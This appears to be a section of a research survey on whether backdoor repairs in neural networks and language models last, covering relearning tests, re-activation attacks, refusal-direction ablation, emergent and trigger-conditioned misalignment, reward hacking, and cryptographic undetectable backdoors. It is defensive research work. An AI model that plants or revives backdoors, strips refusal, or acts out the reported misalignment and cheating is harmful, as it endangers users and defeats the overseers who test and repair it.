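In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, some backdoors returned after pirate training, which shows that they had survived the repair. A backdoor that does not return during harmless retraining may also have survived. A more demanding test trains the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and measures how quickly the old behaviour returns.

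### What the test has to compare

The result depends on whether the repaired model learns the backdoor faster than a model that never had one. That clean model can be a misleading control, though, because a repair may change how fast a model learns anything. These are invented numbers:

| Model | Poisoned examples needed for a 50% ASR |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, then repaired | 100 |
| Never backdoored | 100 |
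| Never backdoored, then put through the same repair | 800 |

The repair probably leaves part of the old backdoor mechanism in place. It makes a clean model learn the backdoor eight times more slowly, but it doesn't cause a similar slowdown in the model that once had the backdoor. If the repaired model is compared only with the untouched model, the backdoor seems to be gone, because the repaired model learns it no faster.

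In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) used this kind of control for a different purpose. They applied each defence to both a backdoored image classifier and a nearly identical twin with no working backdoor, to measure how much accuracy any network loses under that defence. Seven of the eight defences lowered the clean twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. Repairs therefore change even models with no working backdoor, and the same twin would be a good control in a relearning test.

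The control also has to train on the same mixture of data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to teach a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learns from the clean examples that the trigger is what distinguishes the poisoned ones. A control trained on the poisoned examples alone might therefore fail to learn the backdoor, making the repaired model's relearning look suspiciously fast.

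### How quickly image classifiers regained their backdoors

The relearning test that Min and colleagues ran on image classifiers in 2024 covered three network designs. These are averages over four kinds of trigger for one of them:

| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (never backdoored) | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Pruning (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning (I-BAU) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
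| Fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Fine-tuning (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Training on reconstructed triggers (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Training on the real trigger with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| PAM, Min and colleagues' own method | 2.2% | 4.6% |

FST had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of any method right after repair, yet its backdoor came back almost completely. A low ASR right after repair therefore doesn't show that the repair will last. When the original training data contained more poison, however, FT-SAM limited the return of one trigger to an ASR of 32%.

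The number of poisoned images had to be very small. Min and colleagues report that, for a simple patch trigger, doubling the number would have greatly raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the never-backdoored network, which would have made the comparison useless. They didn't put that network through the repairs, which would have been a stricter control. Still, the repairs could explain a gap of more than 80 points only if they made a clean network extraordinarily easy to poison.

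After training on the real trigger, the network may have resisted relearning the backdoor because it had learned to give correct answers when the trigger was present, and the poisoned images had to undo that learning. This could happen even if much of the old mechanism remained.

### Bringing a backdoor back without changing the weights

An attacker often can't retrain a model that somebody else is running, so Min and colleagues also looked for small changes to triggered images that would have the same effect as retraining. These changes raised the ASR of the repaired networks by an average of 66 percentage points. Changes designed against one repair also partly worked on networks repaired in other ways, with an average ASR of 32%.

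An early version of this attack also worked on networks that had never had a backdoor, because it exploited a general weakness of image classifiers. Its success therefore didn't show that a backdoor had survived. Min and colleagues then penalised changes that affected the network repaired using the real trigger. The final version hardly affected clean networks, although this is partly due to the penalty.

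Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, also revived backdoors by slightly altering the trigger, both in image classifiers and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured what was left inside the network as well. For each layer, they compared activations on triggered inputs in the neurons most involved in the backdoor, and computed

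(similarity of repaired to backdoored − similarity of clean to backdoored) / (1 − similarity of clean to backdoored)

The score, averaged over layers, is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. If the two similarities were 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the score would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Several repaired networks had high scores despite an attack success rate close to zero. A high score may mean only that a network still recognises the trigger. Huang and colleagues found that a language model can continue to recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it.

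### Distance from the backdoored weights

To explain the quick return, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original:

(1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × repaired weights

The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. With the usual repairs, the ASR passed 20% once the backdoored weights made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. After training on the real trigger, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues concluded that the usual repairs leave the network so close to the backdoored one that a little retraining can bring the backdoor back.

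Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps pushing after the backdoor has stopped working. Once the ASR is near zero, ordinary training has little error left to correct. PAM therefore computes each update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights W₀,

W + ρ (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

and applies it to the current weights W. The backdoor is more active at that point, so the update still works against it. The number ρ sets how far back to look.

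PAM trains on triggers that BTI has reconstructed, yet after retraining the ASR returned to 92% with BTI's repair and only 4.6% with PAM's. This supports the explanation better than the measurements along the path do, because PAM was designed to increase the distance and the backdoor then did not return. PAM lowered accuracy by about two points. It was also less effective on a harder set of images with 200 categories, where the ASR after retraining rose to 7.5% on average and to 14% for one trigger. All of these networks classify images, and Min and colleagues left language models to future work.

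### How OrthoPurify restores part of the original model

OrthoPurify makes a more targeted edit. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests it on models that describe images and answer questions about them. In these models, a small module called the adapter connects an image encoder to a language model. The attacker fine-tunes the adapter so that a trigger in the image makes the model output the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

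The defender doesn't need the trigger but does need the adapter's weights from before the attack, which are usually public. The repair has four steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to get the change ΔW that fine-tuning made to each matrix.
2. Train the original adapter for a few steps on 64 clean examples, to see what change the ordinary task requires.
3. Compare the ten main input directions of the two changes. Most of the suspect directions lie within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but a few are more than 70 degrees away. Flag any above 50 degrees.
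4. Remove the part of the suspect change that acts on the flagged directions.

For one flagged direction d, of length one, the last step is

W′ = W − (ΔW d)dᵀ

Suppose one row of ΔW is (3, 1, 2) and d is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so the edit subtracts 2.2d from the row and leaves (3, −0.32, 0.24), whose dot product with d is zero. The repaired matrix W′ therefore gives the same output as the original adapter for an input along d. NEEDLE instead stops a component from writing along a direction, even if the component did so before the attack.

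OrthoPurify brought the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Ordinary performance mostly held up, although one model's question-answering score fell from 70 to 61. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the attacker's phrase, and they scored answer quality only on images without a trigger. They show a few good captions for triggered images, but the results don't establish how often the repaired models describe such images correctly.

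### Teaching OrthoPurify's models the backdoor again

Yang and colleagues then retrained repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples, using one 7-billion-parameter model and two of the attacks. Models repaired by pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples. The ASR of models repaired with OrthoPurify rose much more slowly.

CLP, one of the two pruning methods, had never removed these backdoors, leaving attack success rates of 60% and 51%. Fine-Pruning had reduced the rates to 0.6% and 3.7%, so it is the useful comparison. OrthoPurify was clearly better than Fine-Pruning at keeping the backdoor from coming back.

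Yang and colleagues go further and argue that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. To show that, they would need to compare their models with one that never had the backdoor, which they don't do. OrthoPurify's models may still learn the backdoor several times faster than a clean model would.

In another experiment with OrthoPurify, keeping only the flagged part of the adapter's change gave a low attack success rate (ASR). The backdoor therefore also depends on directions that serve the ordinary task. OrthoPurify leaves those directions in place, which is another reason to doubt that it erases the backdoor completely.

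### How far this carries over to text-only models

OrthoPurify could work on a text-only model, because it needs only weight matrices from before and after fine-tuning. In the closest experiment to this, the attacker fine-tuned all seven billion weights, including those of the language model, and OrthoPurify still reduced the attack success rate to zero for both attacks tested. But the trigger was in the image, and the relearning test didn't cover this case.

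Comparing the two weight changes may be harder for a general chat model. Sixty-four clean examples are enough to identify the directions needed for image captioning, but fine-tuning a chat model can involve many unrelated tasks. If the clean examples leave out a task, a direction needed for it could be mistaken for part of a backdoor, and the edit would then remove a useful ability.

The method also can't help with backdoors from pretraining, such as those in the Gaperon models, because no weights from before the attack exist. For a text model with a fine-tuned backdoor, OrthoPurify is promising, but its resistance to relearning is unknown.

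### Evidence from removing facts

The closest evidence on text-only language models comes from research on removing facts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for selected athletes. They changed only some of a model's components each time and compared two ways of choosing them.

Output tracing chooses the components that most affect the model's answer, as activation patching does. The alternative is to find where the model retrieves the fact. Guo and colleagues did this by training probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations and choosing the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. The two methods selected the same number of parameters.

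To test for relearning, the edited models were retrained on the correct sports for half of the athletes and then asked about the other half. The correct answers for the second half can't be worked out from the first, so a model that recovers them must have kept them. The models recovered up to 63% of the facts after edits chosen by output tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers.

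Other tests gave similar results. When Guo and colleagues edited the retrieval layers, the new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions far better, by more than 40 percentage points in one task. After an edit guided by output tracing, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers, so the edit had mostly changed how the model turned that information into an answer. On a separate set of general facts, editing the retrieval layers also caused slightly fewer errors about similar facts that should have stayed the same.

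The relearning result comes from a single task. With the general facts, no method of choosing components allowed much relearning, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods. Guo and colleagues also excluded a task in which they had changed every basketball player's sport to golf, because retraining on half of those players would reasonably lead any model to answer "basketball" for the rest.

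A backdoor has the same problem because it is a single rule. A model that learns the rule from some triggered prompts will apply it to others, whether or not any of the original backdoor remained. A relearning test for backdoors therefore has to compare learning speeds instead of using a held-out half. With a model that has several unrelated backdoors, a researcher might be able to run something closer to Guo and colleagues' test by reviving one backdoor and checking whether the others return.

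### Why the choice of mechanism matters more than the size of the edit

A small edit usually does little damage, but it may be small only because it blocks the last step before the answer. In that case, the model still detects the trigger or retrieves the fact, and retraining can give it another way to produce the output. Guo and colleagues found that relearning differed greatly between edits of equal size. Editing the retrieval layers also worked better in separate tests that limited the exact number of weights changed.

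Yang and colleagues' control experiment supports the same point about whether a repair works immediately. For a patch trigger, the three directions that OrthoPurify flagged contained 3.4% of the adapter's weight change, measured by squared size, and removing them cut the ASR to zero. Removing the three directions most similar to ordinary training took out 15.4% of the change but left the ASR at 84%. Removing three random directions left it at 71% on average, but results varied widely between draws.

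For backdoors, the trigger detector is probably the counterpart of the retrieval layers. *Backdoor Attribution* ranks attention heads by their effect on the answer, which resembles output tracing and may lead to repairs that don't last. Nobody has yet compared editing the trigger detector with editing the top-ranked heads in a backdoored language model. The Gaperon results suggest that this comparison will be hard to run, because trigger detection in Gaperon is spread over so many heads.

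### What relearning can establish

If a backdoor returns much faster than a properly matched clean model learns it, some part of it must have survived. The test doesn't show which part, and it may be only the part that detects the trigger. A slow return is weaker evidence that the backdoor was erased, because different poisoned examples, a higher learning rate or an altered trigger might still revive it.

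The test also doesn't measure how likely a backdoor is to return in normal use, since a company adapting a model has no reason to add poisoned examples. Measuring that takes a separate test, because a repair could pass either one and fail the other. Researchers need to retrain repaired models on ordinary tasks and keep checking whether the trigger works, as in the pirate experiments.

Some recent repairs have been published without results on whether the backdoor returns. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a defence for language models that fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK finds the trigger by hiding each word of a prompt in turn and looking for one that strongly affects the answer but doesn't fit its context. It then uses that trigger to train the model towards the answers a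 frozen copy gives to clean prompts. This reduced the average ASR from 95% to 1%, but the evaluation that Wang and colleagues describe covers only detection, location, efficiency and removal.

NEEDLE hasn't been tested for relearning either, which Kim and colleagues left to future work. A competing method, overwrite fine-tuning, is the closest counterpart in language models to training on the real trigger, which produced lasting repairs in image classifiers. NEEDLE changes the model much less and may leave the trigger detector intact. Researchers could train both repaired models on the same few poisoned examples, and do the same with never-backdoored models that had gone through the same repairs. This would show whether NEEDLE's repair, which has smaller side effects, is also less durable.

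## How broad traits such as refusal and general misalignment are stored

The case for broad retraining rests partly on an intuitive assumption that a trait affecting everything a model does is spread through the weights, so only broad training can change it. If so, a backdoor that produces one insult might be a removable part, while a backdoor that makes a model behave badly in general would not be. Researchers have studied two broad traits closely enough to test this assumption: refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, and emergent misalignment, a general tendency to misbehave that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

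### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated a direction from the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They estimated one direction for each layer and each formatting token after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best on a small validation set.

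Deleting this direction at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. They also refused harmless requests when the direction was added at a single layer. For example, one model declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The column-by-column subtraction that Kim and colleagues later used as a baseline for NEEDLE makes the deletion permanent. It has to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream, from the embeddings to the attention and MLP outputs of the last layer. So although the experiment shows that one direction controls refusal, the weights that write along it may be spread throughout the network.

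The edit also didn't always end refusal. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the edited Llama-2 7B model complied with 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it complied with only 22.6%, so some mechanism for refusal must have survived the edit.

### Several directions and a separate recognition stage

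Later studies confirmed that a single direction can control refusal but found that other directions can too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for vectors that cause refusals when added and, when deleted, prevent refusals but leave harmless answers unchanged. They found cones of such directions, in which any mixture of several basic vectors with non-negative weights also controls refusal.

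They also found that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other, because deleting one can change how active the other is in later layers. Several directions passed a stricter test that rules out this interference. NEEDLE protects refusal by keeping its main edit at right angles to four directions, so it may leave part of the refusal mechanism unprotected.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that models either should decline or decline wrongly. Some prompts were harmful, while others were too vague to answer or asked for something the model couldn't do. The sets produced different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice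 of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal better than adding them did. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for requests that were vague, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly. A defender who tested only by adding directions would have concluded that the directions were interchangeable.

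Refusing a request is separate from recognising it as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Refusal therefore resembles a backdoor in one respect, since the model can still detect the input that normally triggers the behaviour after the behaviour has been suppressed.

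### Safety training that mostly affects the first few words

Safety training can also be narrow in that it changes mainly the beginning of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from and found that, on harmful answers, the word probabilities of the two differed far more at the first few tokens than later on.

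The opening words also had a large effect by themselves. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Conversely, as they gave the chat models more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate at which the models continued harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

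Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People rarely write training examples in which the model starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately never reaches the later tokens where it could be penalised. The resulting refusal behaviour is easy to undo. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

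In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did, so how far safety training reaches into an answer depends on the training method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The activations at those markers clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so better the further the answer had gone, so the model still represents the harm while it continues writing.

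"Shallow" here refers to positions in the output and has no direct connection to how many weights are involved. A change to the first three words of an answer could come from weights in every layer. A backdoor repair could be tested for this kind of shallowness by supplying the first words of the target behaviour. If retraining has changed only how triggered answers begin, those words might be enough to bring back the rest of the behaviour.

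### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, none of which was in the training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The journal version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to them.

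The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Two control models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, didn't become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

The effect has been replicated, but not in every model tested. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it tested, with models of up to 397 billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but cites an earlier study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B.

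### Broad misbehaviour behind a trigger

Emergent misalignment becomes a backdoor when it appears only in the presence of a trigger. The target behaviour is then a general disposition instead of a fixed phrase or action. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three chat models on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. He then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as a world leader:

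| Model | Misaligned answers without the trigger | Misaligned answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

When Saxena trained the models on harmful advice without a trigger, they gave misaligned answers to between 9.5% and 23.5% of the questions. The trigger therefore confined the misbehaviour without weakening it much. It confined the misbehaviour less well for financial advice, where Qwen gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the trigger and 16% without it.

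None of the training data in these runs showed good behaviour, and Saxena concludes that the trigger alone is enough to confine the misbehaviour. But all three models had already been trained as assistants, so they had a normal way of answering when the trigger was missing. That may be why they didn't need the clean examples that usually teach a backdoored model when to behave normally.

Saxena also argues that these triggers differ from those of ordinary backdoors because they still work when reworded. Two paraphrases of the tag instruction produced misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the original. This is weak evidence of a difference, since ordinary backdoors also tolerate variation. Gaperon's French trigger, for example, still worked when its words were reordered.

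### A few features that control misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ranked the features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, then steered the model with the top 1,000. The ten with the strongest effects could make the original model misbehave when added and suppress misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

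The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters. Several others relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues argue that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that making a bad character more active is an easy way to fit a data set of bad advice. This would also bring out the character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

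However, a model can be misaligned in some ways and not others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more crimes but not state more false facts, while a sarcasm feature could make it state false facts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could behave very differently. Deleting one persona feature might therefore remove some kinds of misbehaviour and leave others.

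Separately trained models also change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned on different data, and a direction from one model could suppress misbehaviour in another. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested whether such models also share attention heads. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model along the misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five for all three models.

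They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

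The answers remained coherent. Five heads account for a surprisingly large share of the misbehaviour for a trait this broad. However, more than a tenth of the answers were still misaligned, and the test used only nine questions.

### Compact in the activations but hard to edit in the weights

Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model are the clearest evidence that finding a compact direction may not lead to a working edit. He gave the model the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he used the differences in activations to find a four-dimensional subspace for each subject area. The subspaces for four unrelated areas overlapped strongly.

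Nadaf then deleted this persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Deleting a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But deleting it from a model that had already been fine-tuned removed only about a third of the misbehaviour, and three edits to the finished weights failed.

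One of those edits removed the subspace from the columns of the matrices that write to the residual stream, much as plain deletion does. Nadaf reasoned that a real removal should make the model harder to push into misbehaving along the persona direction, but the push required didn't change. When he estimated the persona direction again in the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

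Nadaf's analysis suggests that the three edits may have failed because they changed the wrong weight directions, in which case their failure doesn't show that the trait is spread through the weights. All three translated the activation directions into weight changes in the same simple way, and the resulting changes overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. The fine-tuning changes were concentrated in a different set of weight directions, which he never edited after training.

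His successful intervention also had a serious drawback. The model trained without the persona subspace didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so deleting the subspace may have prevented it from imitating a bad character at all.

### How quickly good examples reverse it

Emergent misalignment often disappears after very little retraining. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

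With further training, the retrained model that had seen health advice remained more likely than the other to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading, while training on the original subject reverses more of what the model learned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that differences in answer length can make recovery look faster than it is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and later bad examples had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. This makes a low misalignment rate after brief retraining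 less convincing as evidence of recovery, though it doesn't show that Wang and colleagues' data had the same problem.

### How retraining can create a trigger

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that seemed cured would still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training data. They told models trained on insecure code to write the answer inside a Python string. For a model trained on a mixture of ordinary recipes and fish recipes containing poison, they used prompts that mentioned fishing or the sea.

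| How the model was trained | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | 0% | 8.7% on the most affected of three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

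The result in the last row changes the conclusion drawn from one of the original controls. Training on code requested for teaching seems to cause misalignment in GPT-4.1, but the misalignment appears mainly when a question is framed as class material. In GPT-4o, the misalignment rate was only 0.3%.

The third row is closest to what a defender would do, and its result is the weakest. The 0.41% rate with the cue is ten times the rate without it, but the test covered eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, so the difference is probably about ten answers against one. Retraining removed nearly all the misbehaviour even with the cue present. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with other training data and another model, so chance is a less likely explanation for the remainder.

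No attacker chose these triggers. A model that misbehaves on every prompt has no trigger. Training it on good chat examples then corrects its behaviour more on prompts that resemble chat than on prompts that resemble code, so the presence of code begins to affect whether it misbehaves. Part of this difference may predate the repair, since Betley and colleagues had already noticed stronger misalignment in coding contexts.

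The same thing happened in Anthropic's 2025 study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training with chat-style prompts made the models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, which Anthropic called context-dependent misalignment. A developer who tested only chat would have thought the models were fixed. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives another reason to test agents separately: its fine-tuned models' scores had fallen by similar amounts on general safety benchmarks, but the models clearly differed in how they behaved as agents.

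Inoculation prompting, one proposed remedy, can strengthen a trigger. It adds to the bad training examples a system prompt that asks for or excuses the behaviour, so the model has less reason to learn to misbehave without being asked. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a backdoor that makes GPT-4.1 answer as Hitler when a question demands a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time on such questions. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. The rate was close to 100% when that prompt was restored. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates.

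The toxic persona feature might help to find such hidden conditions. Wang and colleagues saw it become more active when only 5% of the training data was malicious, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. With 5% insecure code in the training data, Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment when prompts contained a coding cue. Perhaps the feature reflects misbehaviour that doesn't appear in answers to ordinary questions, but nobody has measured the feature and tested the cue on the same models.

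### Breadth of behaviour and spread of storage

How many situations a trait affects and how much of the network stores it are separate properties, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Stored in a small part of the network | Spread through the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow behaviour** | Microsoft's backdoor in fewer than ten neurons | Li and Kim's backdoor across the MLPs of many layers in Llama-2-7B |
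| **Broad behaviour** | Emergent misalignment from a rank-1 adapter | No clear example |

The rank-1 adapter is better evidence of compact storage than any direction in the activations. It changes only one weight matrix, and Rao and colleagues confirmed that this can make a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned. But the adapter may only switch on an ability the model already had. If Wang and colleagues are right about personas, the model learned to act like a villain during pretraining, and nobody knows how many weights store that ability.

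The fourth combination probably exists, but the available candidates are doubtful. Nadaf's edits could have failed because storage is spread across many weights or because the edited weights were poorly chosen. Refusal has several independent directions, yet *SafeSeek* removed most of it by deleting a small share of a model's attention heads and neurons.

If a backdoor's target behaviour is general misalignment, a defender may therefore need to break only the link between the trigger and a persona the model already had, rather than retrain the model's whole character. Other triggers could still activate the persona. Deleting the persona would be more thorough but could damage legitimate uses such as fiction. When Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing a related set of weight directions, the model's measured preference for in-character answers when asked to play a bad character fell from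 9.31 to 3.50, while a random constraint of the same size had almost no effect. A NEEDLE-style direction, estimated by comparing triggered and untriggered answers, would probably contain much of the persona. Kim and colleagues didn't test a backdoor of this kind, so it is unknown how much removing that direction would harm legitimate uses.

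## What can be proved about finding and removing backdoors

Only a proof can show that a method works against every backdoor, because an attacker can always build one that experiments haven't tested. Such proofs depend on assumptions about the model, the attacker and the defender's computing power. The main results set limits on what inspection and retraining can guarantee, but they also show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it.

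### Undetectable from answers and undetectable from weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The trigger is a small change to the input rather than a fixed word.

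A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Undetectability is called black-box if it holds against a defender who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and white-box if it holds even against a defender who has every weight.

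The black-box result covers any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can produce. The company adds a checker that runs beside the original network and reads part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network and gives the answer the attacker wants. A defender would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

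This checker is a deliberately built version of the one that Gu and colleagues drew beside a classifier in 2017. Someone who can read the weights may well notice it and delete it, so the backdoor is about as local as a backdoor can be. But methods such as NEEDLE start from triggered inputs, which the defender can't produce here.

The white-box result covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights: random Fourier features, which use cosines, and random ReLU networks. In the cosine version, the company uses the agreed training procedure and data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but hides a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classification. A defender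 who could recognise the tampering could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone can efficiently attack the cosine networks without the key at least as well as with it.

### Extensions to deeper networks

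*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to general networks by assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The result requires honest trainers to scramble their models too, and current methods for doing this are far too slow for practical use. The version for language models needs a further assumption about hiding messages in text.

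*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another construction, for transformer language models, in which no efficient defender can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. The construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so the proof doesn't rule out that a defender could tell the model contains a backdoor.

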